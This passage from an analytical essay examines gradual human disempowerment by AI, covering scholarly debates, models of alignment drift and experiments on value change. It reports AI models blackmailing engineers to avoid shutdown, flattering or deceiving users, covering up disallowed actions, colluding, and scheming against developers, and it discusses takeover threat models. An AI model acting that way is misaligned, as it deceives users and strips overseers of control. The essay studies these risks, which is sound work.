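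Another commenter compared AI culture to the French Enlightenment. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, who was hostile to much of what it stood for, because few writers were as witty and none of them supported the court. AI may make witty writing easy to produce. If groups friendly to humans paid for only 1 per cent of the AI systems generating content and their opponents paid for 99 per cent, both might still produce material about as engaging as people can absorb, and people could then pick the side they preferred. This assumes a limit to how engaging content can get. If persuasion keeps improving with more computing power, the opponents would win.

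### Who would push the leaders out

In his argument about the state, Davidson says that a few countries, mainly the US and China, and a few AI companies will dominate, and that perhaps dozens of people run them. He asks why those people would compete so hard, or accept so much cultural change, that they lost power themselves, especially when they could have honest AI advisers to warn them.

He thinks they could coordinate fairly easily, because the situation is probably a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which can have a stable cooperative solution. In an invented example, two governments each get 3 a year if both hold back and 1 a year if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 that year and the other gets nothing. If each responds to a betrayal by racing forever, a government that betrays gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later year. So neither gains overall by betraying as long as it values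 next year at least half as much as this one. The calculation fails if a single betrayal can win the whole contest, because the other government then has no later chance to punish it. A lead in AI might be decisive in that way.

Davidson says that, as a last resort, the leaders could sit in a bunker or have their brains scanned while their AI delegates competed fiercely, and afterwards control whatever the delegates had won.

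One of the paper's authors found it easy to imagine leaders losing power. A leader might accept a bargain such as a hundred years of wealth and power, after which their AI takes over and does as it pleases. Each leader who accepts puts pressure on the rest, since those who refuse fall behind in the meantime. Cooperation is also hard because the parties must agree how to split the gains, and often no split is clearly correct. Davidson answered that this story must involve misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The author disagreed, saying that people simply face trade-offs and choose the short term.

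Both have a point, since an AI that does as it pleases after a century is not a faithful heir, but in this story the leader's impatience put it in that position. The author then gave what they called their true objection, which is that safe AI may perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition stops people from using it. The world would then know how to align AI but still have misaligned AI. "Solving alignment" can mean either knowing how to align AI or having aligned the systems in use, and Davidson's argument requires the second.

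Kulveit's own reply was that formal power need not be real power, and like Duvenaud he cites the British monarchy. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from a chain of customs collectors going back to about the 13th century. In the beginning the monarch had a lot of say over the charges and could spend the money, and now he can't in any real sense. People might likewise receive the income of an AI economy on paper while having very little say in how it is raised or used. (Kulveit also expects official AI systems to serve the institution and not the person at its head, which is a claim about alignment targets.)

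A commenter on the post objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. His son regained the throne with more restrictions, and James II lost it after defying Parliament again. The American colonies broke away by force, and France executed Louis XVI. British kings gave up their remaining power peacefully only after these events. On this view, the AI equivalent would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the remaining countries surrendering, which is close to the traditional picture of AI takeover. Another commenter added that medieval kings had never held the power they claimed. They depended on landowners and nobles, who needed a royal court to settle their disputes, and that reason for having kings disappeared as kings gained real power.

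The monarchy shows that an office can survive the loss of its power, but at almost every step somebody else wanted that power and took it. If AI systems took it, the story would require misaligned AI, and if other people did, it would be closer to power concentration. Both cases fit Davidson's view. Kulveit's example would be stronger if he could show a king's authority fading without a rival gaining it.

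### Three conditions for humans staying in charge

Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, took a position similar to Davidson's in a comment on the original paper. He expects a frightening power concentration, or straightforwardly misaligned AI, and not the complete disempowerment of humans, provided that three conditions hold:

- Developers who want to prevent AI systems from telling egregious lies or tampering with measurements can do so fairly easily.
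- No powerful society gives highly productive AI systems strong rights, especially property rights, before it is fairly confident that they share human values.
- No war breaks out that could destroy humanity or consume all its resources indefinitely.

Under these conditions, Roger says, capital will have human owners who know what their AI systems are doing and can put them to other uses. Politicians will be able to change a system that has obviously bad consequences, and people will still choose what to read and watch. He isn't sure the conditions will hold. For systems able to replace humans, he puts the chance of scheming, meaning that an AI secretly works against its developers, at perhaps 20 per cent, and the chance of serious lying without scheming at perhaps another 10 per cent. But he thinks that if a condition failed, it would be catastrophic in many more scenarios than the paper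 describes, so it may be better to work on the conditions directly.

One of the paper's authors replied that much of the harm from manipulation and bad business practice comes from ruthless optimisation that doesn't involve lying. AI systems might also acquire considerable decision-making power without any legal rights. The author admitted having very little idea what their own stocks were doing, and said that many chief executives don't understand most of what happens in their companies.

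Roger agreed about the stocks and pointed out that shareholders get paid anyway. He wrote that if rich shareholders want to fill the world with happy lizards, they will probably be able to. He asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and what would stop a politician from winning an election by promising to feed people instead of building gold statues of AI gods. He wanted a simple story, plausible at each step, that ended with AI systems colonising the stars for purposes no human endorsed.

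The paper's author expected his condition about AI rights to break down first, and some people want that to happen. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, assume that human-level AI systems will be misaligned by default and will therefore be in strategic competition with people. They propose giving such systems basic private-law rights, such as the rights to own property and make contracts, as a foundation for further regulation. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an episode of the AI risk research podcast AXRP, Assadi argues that AI systems with property would not kill or rob people, because doing so would undermine a property system that was extremely valuable to them.

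Even if Assadi is right that people would keep what they already have, their share of total wealth could still shrink. If humans kept 100 units of wealth while AI systems went from nothing to 9,900, humans would own 1 per cent of the total without anyone having stolen from them. They would be disempowered relative to AI systems, and this could happen even if every AI obeyed the law throughout. This is probably the easiest reply to Davidson's point that humans own the capital, though it starts with humans choosing to let AI systems own things.

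### How unlikely, and aligned to what

Davidson accepts that there are coherent scenarios in which all humans lose power even though developers have solved alignment. He guesses that they are a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He gives no calculation for this ratio and doesn't estimate the probability of either outcome. If the more familiar catastrophes had a 20 per cent chance of happening, the chance of all humans losing power for good in this way would still be 2 per cent. One of the paper's authors complained that gradual disempowerment only had to be plausible enough to be worth considering, and Davidson agreed and added a qualification to his summary.

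He also sees gradual disempowerment as less urgent than a coup or an AI takeover. People may have no time to respond to those once the danger is apparent, but they could watch gradual disempowerment happen, understand it better than anyone does today, and use powerful AI to help fix it. This makes sense if people can still act on what they learn, but Kulveit and colleagues claim that this ability will decline.

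*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that concentration alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available means of correction would fail. This argument also applies to Davidson's preferred scenario. Another commenter on the paper put the chance of gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or the loss of democracy at around 40 per cent, combining outcomes that Davidson wants to keep apart.

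Much of the disagreement depends on what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment don't require misalignment if an aligned AI is one that does what its developer wants and approves, and resolves conflicts between those wants in a way that isn't egregiously bad. They do require it if "aligned" means something much more demanding, such as carrying out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Davidson disagrees even about the modest standard. If AI met it, he would be much less worried about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI. When a commenter pointed out that such an AI would hardly be seeking power either, Davidson clarified that he was comparing his overall worry about the two risks.

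### Flawed but not hostile

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is most distinctive when AI is somewhat misaligned and stays that way. Such systems do well on tasks people can check and have no plans to take over, but they don't fully represent anyone's interests. If AI is badly misaligned, the danger is the familiar one of AI seeking power. If it is very well aligned, he thinks the argument for gradual disempowerment fails.

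He doubts that AI would stay in this middle range. Companies would set millions of superintelligent AI systems to work on alignment. These systems would think more than a hundred times faster than people, so three years of gradual disempowerment would give each one more than three centuries of thought. Systems that were aligned enough would make progress and produce better-aligned systems, which would make more progress. Systems that were not aligned enough would make little progress. They might sabotage the work on purpose, which would again be a case of power-seeking AI. Or they might care only about getting their reward and not hide anything, which he thinks people would probably notice.

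A simple invented model captures the argument and shows where it could fail. Let *m* be the fraction of an AI system's effort that goes to something other than what people want, and suppose each generation of AI helps to align the next, so that *m* is multiplied by a constant *k*:

m′ = km

With *k* at 0.5, a fraction of 20 per cent falls to 10, then 5, then 2.5. With *k* at 1.5, it rises to 30, then 45, then more than 67. It stays at 20 only if *k* is exactly 1, which would be a coincidence. But suppose that each generation is also harder to align than the last, because it is more capable and does more complicated work, and that this adds a fixed amount *c*:

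m′ = km + c

With *k* at 0.5 and *c* at 10 per cent, *m* settles at 20 per cent over successive generations. Davidson raises this possibility himself when he suggests that alignment may get harder as AI becomes more intelligent and does more complex things. Whether the middle range is stable then depends on whether alignment research keeps up with the growing difficulty or eventually gets ahead of it. Nobody has measured either quantity for the systems he has in mind.

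Davidson then makes the best case he can for the view he doubts. He imagines about 20 frontier AI companies spread across rival blocs, such as the US, China, Europe and the Middle East, with hundreds of smaller firms adapting their products. In this scenario, AI systems that are misaligned but don't seek power have large competitive advantages. Suppose a faithful AI earns its owner 10 units, while a misaligned one produces 5,000 but diverts 99 per cent of them to its own purposes. The owner chooses the misaligned one because it still leaves them 50 units. Owners who do this do better than neighbours who refuse, but humanity's share of the total falls to 1 per cent.

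Culture then adapts to justify the choice. People start to say they have no standing to judge an AI that wants to make paperclips. Successionism, the belief that it is good or acceptable for AI to replace humanity, becomes popular, as does indifference to anything more than 20 years away. Some people keep their money invested and still think clearly, but they are a shrinking minority and have to use misaligned AI to keep up.

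The elites fail to stop this because there are hundreds of them, they disagree bitterly, and they have little selfish reason to act. They aren't going to die, and they lose only the chance to use the universe for something humans value. They also can't rely on their AI systems to make binding agreements. To check that a rival's AI will honor an agreement, a country's own AI would have to inspect the rival's training data and code, which the rival won't allow because nobody has verified the inspecting AI either.

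Davidson calls this a coherent threat model but remains unconvinced. He says culture often changes radically because older generations die off, which wouldn't happen in this future. A commenter answered that old people usually lose their influence long before they die, as they leave work and lose touch, and that the paper predicts the same for almost everyone. Davidson also expects power to be more concentrated than in his story, which would make coordination easier. He then considered a version in which alignment is solved but companies don't sell truthful AI because customers prefer flattery. He found it more convincing than he had expected, though still not a large risk.

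### Flaws that were there from the start

Davidson's view does not require AI values to drift. The AI systems in his most distinctive scenario are somewhat misaligned when companies release them, and the harm would follow even if their values never changed, because they would go on diverting the same 99 per cent. Most of the harm would stop if institutions did not change, because it depends on the public learning to tolerate the diversion and on firms handing over more of the economy.

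Under the two freezing questions, Davidson's scenario therefore falls in the same cell as the trading firms whose obedient AI systems no board can overrule. But the harm from the trading firms would occur even if their AI had been well aligned when it was released. With well-aligned AI, the harm in Davidson's scenario mostly wouldn't occur, or it would fall on everyone except a few owners, which he counts as power concentration. His view is not a theory of AI value drift, because his argument depends on initial flaws in AI values.

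AI values do change in one part of his story. As customers care less about the truth, companies invest less in making their AI products truthful, and each new product is a little more addictive and flatters its users a little more subtly. The market rewards this, so the AI people use gets worse with each release, even though no deployed system has to change.

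## Institutions change the values of the AI systems they use

Davidson's story about flattering AI products assumes that customers' tastes shape the next AI system a company releases. If that system then shapes customers' tastes, the two influence each other in a loop. This suggests a position in which institutions and AI values both drift, because institutions change the values of the AI systems they use and those systems then push institutions further from what people want.

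This isn't Kulveit and colleagues' thesis, but parts of their paper allow for it. They write that once AI systems create, spread and select cultural material, selection may favour whatever AI systems can easily understand and pass on, or whatever benefits those systems. They imagine an extreme case in which culture serves "whatever objectives emerge from the interaction of AI systems", and another in which almost all economic activity goes towards AI operations with goals irrelevant to people, though no owner asked for either outcome.

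It is unclear whose objectives these are. They might be the dispositions of individual AI systems, in which case AI values have changed. Or "objectives" might only describe where the whole network is heading, as when people say that a market wants growth. In that case, every AI system in the network could be exactly as its developer released it. The six claims are compatible with either interpretation, though Kulveit and colleagues also cite Dan Hendrycks, who expects selection to favour selfish AI systems.

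In the online discussion of the paper, one critic who rejected most of its mechanisms found value drift more plausible, unless developers made large and lasting sacrifices to prevent it. But he didn't think the paper's account of gradual disempowerment described that problem well. The loop therefore has fewer supporters than either of the simpler readings. But more experiments support it, because researchers can watch a model change in a laboratory but not a state.

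An institution can change AI values in at least four ways. It can train AI on market feedback, publish AI-generated text that later developers collect as training data, rewrite the alignment target, or let agents learn from their own experience.

### Training on what sells

Suppose a company has a model write two versions of an advert, shows both to customers, and trains the model on the version more of them prefer. If false claims help adverts win, the winning adverts will contain more of them than the losing ones, and training will push the model towards making false claims even though nobody asked it to lie.

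The effect of one round can be small. If 2 per cent of adverts contain a false claim, and these beat honest adverts 60 per cent of the time, then about 2.4 per cent of the winners contain a false claim. If the model copies the winners exactly and the company repeats the process, the share reaches about 11 per cent after ten rounds, while the company sees only that its adverts are selling better.

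El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, ran one round of this kind of training. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each item, a model wrote competing versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each commented on them and chose one. El and Zou trained the models on the versions the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the models were also trained to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about products, candidates and articles that the models hadn't seen in training.

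The table shows the text-feedback results. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model finished above an even split with its untrained version. "Flagged" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task | Model | Gain | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
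| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour. Harm rose in nine of their ten comparisons, even though they had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the source article gave the toll as at least 78.

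The paper's results don't clearly show the trade of honesty for success that its title suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. With the simpler training method, Qwen's sales pitches misrepresented products 57 per cent more often while winning almost no extra customers. Llama's posts became more engaging and less false. Training on an audience's choices usually made the models less honest, but the dishonesty didn't always make them more successful.

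The researchers also showed 925 pairs of Llama's sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained model's version 56.2 per cent of the time. This supports using the simulated audience as a guide to what persuades people, although it doesn't show that the false claims made the pitches more persuasive.

The simulated audience and the rules of each contest stayed the same throughout. Audience members didn't grow used to false posts or vote for different policies. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed market can change a model, which is only half of the loop. Freezing institutions would have prevented the harm if the decision to start training on sales counts as an institutional change; otherwise, only freezing AI values would have.

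*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports a similar effect on honesty. Models trained on the answers that biased simulated users preferred became consistently less honest, and reducing the share of bad examples in the training data helped only slightly.

A similar change reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had tuned on users' thumbs-up ratings. According to the RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, a lecture in an online textbook, the model began flattering everything and encouraging bad ideas. OpenAI had missed the problem in its tests before release, which included trials with some users. It withdrew the update within days because the flattery was absurd enough for everyone to notice. Davidson describes a slight increase in flattery with each release, which would give nobody such an obvious reason to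 complain.

In these cases a new version of a model replaced an old one, so AI values changed between versions. AI value drift in the strict sense would require a company to keep updating the same running system on its customers' reactions. Competition could also change the mix of AI systems in use without any further training. If firms bought whichever existing model made them the most sales, more persuasive models would become more common.

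### AI-made text in later training data

Developers train new models on huge collections of text, and AI systems write a growing part of it, so older models can influence newer ones. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Sydney was emotionally volatile, defensive about its identity, and sometimes manipulative or hostile. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers then trained later models on text that included those posts and articles.

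Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out Sydney-like behaviour in Llama 3.1 405B, a model made by a different company, Meta. Companies now usually adjust their public models to prevent such behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues say that the harm has been small, and they treat Sydney as an early example of a cultural strain that spreads because machines can easily represent and reproduce it.

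The example is suggestive, but much of it has another explanation. People spread Sydney because they found it fascinating, so they did much of the selecting. A model that can play Sydney when prompted has learned a character, as it has learned Hamlet, and may behave quite differently by default. To show that AI-made text changes AI values, researchers would need to add such text to a model's training and see whether its default behaviour changed.

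Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, did something close to this to improve behaviour. Earlier tests had placed AI models in fictional dilemmas, and some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of chats and hadn't prepared the model to act on its own with tools. In that setting, it acted as its original training text had taught it to expect an AI to act, and those expectations probably came largely from science fiction. In one scenario, the model misbehaved much more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

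They then had a language model write 14 million tokens (words or fragments of words) of new stories about AI systems that behaved well, and trained a base model on the stories before its usual chat training. The stories weren't about blackmail, but the resulting model misbehaved significantly less in the test dilemmas. With a larger set that also included documents about Claude's constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

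The experiment shows that text an AI has written about AI can change how a later model behaves, and makes it plausible that stories about hostile AI would have the opposite effect. But the researchers chose their documents carefully and concentrated them in a separate stage of training, whereas conversations with Sydney were a tiny part of what developers collected from the web. El and Zou mention a less visible route, which Cloud and colleagues discovered, in which language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in the data they generate. Filtering out alarming stories wouldn't remove those signals.

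Here too, AI values change when a new model replaces an old one. In this route, though, the two models can come from different companies, and nobody has to intend the change or even know about it. Each company decides how to filter its own data, but all of them collect that data from a culture that the others' products have helped to shape.

### Rewriting the alignment target

In the online discussion, one of the paper's authors imagined a government using a slightly superhuman AI internally. Some officials want the AI's constitution to favour world peace, and others want it to put domestic interests first. This struggle leaves the AI with confused instructions, and it never works out how countries could cooperate. Meanwhile, factions inside the government compete to edit the constitution. The AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure, and everyone else is permanently marginalised.

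Every AI in this story could follow its current constitution perfectly. The constitution changes because the institution is divided, and the retrained AI then strengthens the faction that won the last edit, which makes it easier for that faction to win the next one. This is the clearest example of the loop in the paper's authors' writing. It also persuaded a critic who had argued that aligned AI would prevent most of the paper's scenarios. He agreed that aligning an AI to a target seriously at odds with humanity's interests, because of infighting or anything else, could cause an existential problem.

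Developers can rewrite a target in two ways. The quicker way is to edit the standing instructions that a deployed model receives with every conversation. In May 2025, after someone changed its instructions, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorised. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. xAI apologised, blamed outdated instructions and removed them. Such an edit takes effect at once and can be undone just as fast, because the model's weights stay the same. Whether Grok's values changed for those few hours depends on whether the instructions count as part of the system.

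The slower way is to train a new model on a new text, as Anthropic does with its January 2026 constitution. AI values then change when the new model replaces the old one. Kutasov and colleagues give the best available evidence on how much they change.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced dilemmas like those in the tests and behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users on their own ethical dilemmas in line with the constitution, worked just as well. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution, and without that step the rate was 19 per cent.

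Training on near-copies of the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from the training examples. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model might memorise the constitution without adopting its values. The *Alignment Science Blog*, where Anthropic publishes this work, also describes a method that teaches a model its specification before alignment training, so that the training generalises better.

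Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also notes that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and have tried to cover up disallowed actions.

This partly weakens the story about the factions, because a faction that won control of the text might find that the AI followed it in the situations its trainers had anticipated and behaved unpredictably in the rest. But anyone trying to restore the original constitution would face the same difficulty. The people with the time, data and expertise to train the model properly therefore have more influence over its values than the people who write the text, and in most governments those would be different people.

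### Agents that learn on the job

An AI agent can change without retraining if it records what it has done and consults the record before it acts. Suppose a customer service agent gives a refund and the customer rates it highly. The agent records the refund and the rating, so it has a reason to offer a refund at the next complaint. Because the company chose the rating system, the agent gradually comes to follow the company's measure of success.

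Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of such a service job with the model Qwen2.5-72B. The agent's behaviour was stable until about round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. A single interaction between rounds 50 and 60 was enough to cause the change. The agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings.

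In a broader test, the researchers gave seven leading models records of past successes and failures in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60 per cent of cases, models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had worked before, against the interests of users or the company. One medical agent, whose records showed that earlier patients had liked reassurance, told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Without the records, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote most of the records, so the 60 per cent figure is evidence of how readily models follow misleading records, but not much evidence of how often real work produces them.

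In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solved ordinary programming problems for three rounds and wrote notes on the strategies that had worked. With these notes, it refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, although nothing in the programming problems had encouraged harmful code. Telling the agent to treat its notes as references and decide for itself raised refusals only to 66.9 per cent.

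Safety declined more slowly when training changed the models' weights. Shao and colleagues studied models that set themselves coding tasks and trained on the results. The models' safety scores fell gradually over 200 training steps, although the tasks contained nothing openly harmful, and an extra round of safety training recovered only part of the loss. Companies may find this gradual decline easier to catch because regular tests would show a trend, whereas an agent with a memory can pass every test until it learns the wrong lesson.

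In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), Han, Xiong and colleagues tested how well alignment training holds up under this kind of experience. Models solved maths problems either with a coding tool, which cost 0.7 units, or by unaided reasoning, which cost 0.2. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The extra 0.5 units is worth paying on a hard problem if the tool raises the chance of a correct answer by at least 10 percentage points. On an easy problem the tool would have to raise it by about 42 points, so skipping it is usually sensible.

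After five rounds of easy problems, the models also used the tool less on hard ones. Qwen3-4B's use fell from 45 to 25 per cent. Two versions that the researchers had specially trained to use the tool started higher, at 59 and 57 per cent, but fell to 29 and 17. Their accuracy on hard problems also ended slightly below that of the model without the special training. Using a tool is closer to a work habit than a value, so this is a loss of alignment only in a loose sense, but it does show that deliberate training can wear off after very little contrary experience.

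Their other experiment is closer to gradual disempowerment, because the agents changed one another. Eight agents each chose whether to collude. If enough of them did, the colluders' capital grew by 20 per cent, and if too few did, it shrank by 20 per cent. Those who stayed out kept what they had. An agent could therefore expect to gain by colluding if it thought the chance of reaching the threshold was above one half. The agents then saw everyone's choices and the results, and chose again, for three rounds.

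When collusion needed four agents to succeed, training against it reduced the initial collusion rate from 76.8 per cent to 57.1 or 35.7 per cent, depending on the method. The rate then rose again as agents saw collusion succeed. When it needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and discouraged further ones. Whether the same models, with the same training, drifted therefore depended on how many colluders the rules required. This supports the idea that institutions shape AI values, and it also means that a well-designed institution could prevent the drift without changing the models.

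More recent work finds similar effects from the memories that AI products keep about their users. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), biased memories made every model tested use its tools worse, even when only a small part of what the model retrieved was biased, while neutral memories had little effect. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) reports that stored details about a user's persona shifted models' written reasoning on questions without a checkable answer. These effects were medium to large, and training reduced but did not remove them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how an agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes can turn a user's mild preference into a strong one and eventually act against what the user wanted.

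All of these agents changed while in use. If their memory counts as part of the system, as with the vending agent, this is AI value drift in the strict sense. For the people an agent serves, the difference between memory and weights matters mainly because deleting a memory is much easier than retraining a model.

A company may not want to delete it, however. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that the experience one agent had stored was also useful to other models, so an organisation can give it to any of its agents. If bad habits transfer too, which the study didn't set out to test, a company could replace its model and still have the drift, because the habits would be stored in its records as much as in any AI.

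### From a model to a society

No one has shown AI values changing in this way across a whole society. The experiments lasted a few rounds of training or at most a hundred rounds of simulated work, often with small models and mostly with simulated people. Except in the collusion game, where the agents were each other's environment, researchers kept the institution fixed. They measured how institutions change AI values, but not how changed AI values affect institutions.

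The cases outside the laboratory are few, and companies reversed most of them. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update, xAI removed Grok's instructions, and developers suppress Sydney. In each case the company still wanted to fix the problem, because customers and journalists complained and it cared what they thought. The loop becomes dangerous when an institution has drifted so far that it prefers the changed AI, and there is no documented example of that yet. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o for good in February 2026, many users who were attached to the model protested, but the company went ahead.

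Different companies' models don't seem to be changing in the same direction. In Affonso's games, cooperation fell between generations of OpenAI's smallest models and rose between generations of Google's. Such changes could still do harm, but they don't look like the result of a common pressure that is making all AI systems worse for people.

Even so, modest influences could matter if each side strengthens the other. Suppose we could score how far institutions have drifted from what people want, *x*, and how far AI values have, *y*. Let each have a drift of 10 from its own causes, plus a fraction of the other's:

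x = 10 + ay and y = 10 + bx

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, each score settles at 20. Freezing AI values at 10 would reduce institutional drift only from 20 to 15, so most of the problem would remain and the institutional reading would be nearly right. If *a* and *b* are both 0.9, each score settles at 100. Freezing AI values at 10 would reduce institutional drift from 100 to 19, so most of the harm would require both kinds of change. If the product of *a* and *b* reaches 1, the scores never settle.

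The experiments in this section suggest that *b*, the influence of institutions on AI values, is above zero in small, artificial settings. Nobody has a comparable estimate of *a*.

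## What other accounts of gradual loss of control assume about AI goals

Accounts of a slow loss of human control date back to at least 2002, before Kulveit and colleagues published theirs, and they make very different assumptions about the AI systems' goals. In some accounts, the wrong kinds of mind multiply fastest. In others, AI systems have faulty goals from the start, do as their owners ask, or have no stated goals.

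In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses "disenfranchisement" for the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops. Most people could be disenfranchised by any of three routes he distinguishes. AI systems could actively seize power, a group of people could use AI to seize power, or AI could make the world so complex that people can no longer understand or shape it. Bales examines only the first route.

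Many of these accounts describe AI systems that did not exist when the accounts were written. So for the two freezing questions to apply, each freeze has to start at the point in the story where people begin to rely on AI widely.

### Selection among minds

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted possible disasters for humanity into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. Whimpers take a long time, and one example is evolution eroding our potential, or even our core values.

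He expected machine minds, and uploads (human minds copied onto computers), to reproduce almost instantly, so they could evolve far faster than people. Some would spend part of their resources on "hobbies", meaning anything they value that isn't productive. Those who spent everything on growth would outcompete them. If property rights were nearly perfect, the hobbyists would keep what they had while their share of the total shrank. Otherwise they could die out. Kulveit and colleagues drew a similar distinction 23 years later, between relative and absolute disempowerment.

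Bostrom thought societies could protect hobbyists by taxing everyone else, but a society that did so would fall behind one that didn't. He concluded that the remedy may require a "singleton", a single agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence.

Most of the change in his account comes from some kinds of mind displacing others. But he adds that machine minds able to predict their own evolution could "modify themselves accordingly right away" instead of waiting for rivals to outcompete them. That would be AI value drift in the strict sense, and it would speed up the process, but the process would still work without it. Freezing both the mix of minds and the values of each one would stop the erosion. Freezing institutions would not, because his remedy is an institution that doesn't exist yet.

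Bostrom called the argument a suggestive narrative rather than a rigorous proof. He developed it in a companion paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, which argues that under certain conditions the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits succeed. In *The concept of existential risk* (2011), he offered a new classification meant to improve on his earlier one.

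In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety imagines companies giving AI agents goals and limits on how to pursue them. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The less restricted agent has more options, so it usually earns more, and other companies copy it. Companies also stop checking the work, because months pass without anyone finding a mistake. Hendrycks calls the traits that spread this way "selfishness", by which he means that the agents expand their own influence at people's expense, whether or not they have selfish feelings.

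His central claim is that evolutionary forces will influence "which AIs succeed and are copied", which can happen without any agent changing its values. But later in the story AI systems design their own successors, and the systems with the fewest constraints "drift the furthest away from their intended nature". So he describes both selection and change from one generation to the next.

Evolutionary biologists separate these effects with an equation that George Price published in 1970. Let *z* be how often an agent cuts corners, and let *w* be how many copies companies make of it. From one generation to the next, the average of *z* changes by

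Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

The covariance term measures selection and is positive when agents that cut more corners are copied more. The other term measures how much the copies differ from their originals.

Suppose 80 of 100 agents never cut corners and the other 20 do so half the time, for an average of 10 per cent. In the next generation, companies run one copy of each careful agent and two of each careless one. The careless agents now number 40 out of 120, so the average rises to about 17 per cent, although each copy behaves like its original. If every copy also cuts corners 5 percentage points more often than its original, the average reaches about 22 per cent. Hendrycks's argument needs only the covariance term, which is the increase from copying careless agents more often. Changes between originals and copies would make the outcome it predicts happen sooner.

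Freezing only individual agents would therefore leave most of the harm in place. Freezing the mix of agents as well would stop it. Freezing institutions would also stop much of it, because the selfish agents become dangerous only after people give them control of bank accounts, staff and strategic decisions.

Which AI agents spread also depends on the rules. Suppose breaking a law saves a company 10 units, and the fine is 100. If the authorities catch one offence in 20, the company gains 5 units on average each time a less restricted agent breaks the law, so such agents spread. If they catch one in five, the company loses 10 on average and drops the agent. Hendrycks proposes regulation and institutions that encourage cooperation, so he doesn't regard the result as inevitable.

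*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, treats selection and goal drift separately. It places selection among the risks from competition between developers, and goal drift among the risks from rogue AI, which arise inside the systems themselves. This is clearer than the earlier paper, which a reader could easily take to be entirely about AI systems changing their goals.

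### Christiano's two failures

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, tells two stories in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought they described the most important problems we would face if we failed to solve intent alignment, which means getting AI systems to try to do what their users want. Both stories therefore assume misalignment, but the AI systems in them have different goals.

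Christiano's "going out with a whimper" story is about measurement. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. It is easy to test which message persuades Bob to vote for Alice, and much harder to test whether voting for Alice would bring about the society Bob wants. Machine learning widens this gap because it can try a huge number of strategies for reaching whatever people can measure. In his story, police AI drives down complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors own shares in very profitable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into believing their money is changing the world. People notice that something is wrong and correct the measures for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning and people automate those too.

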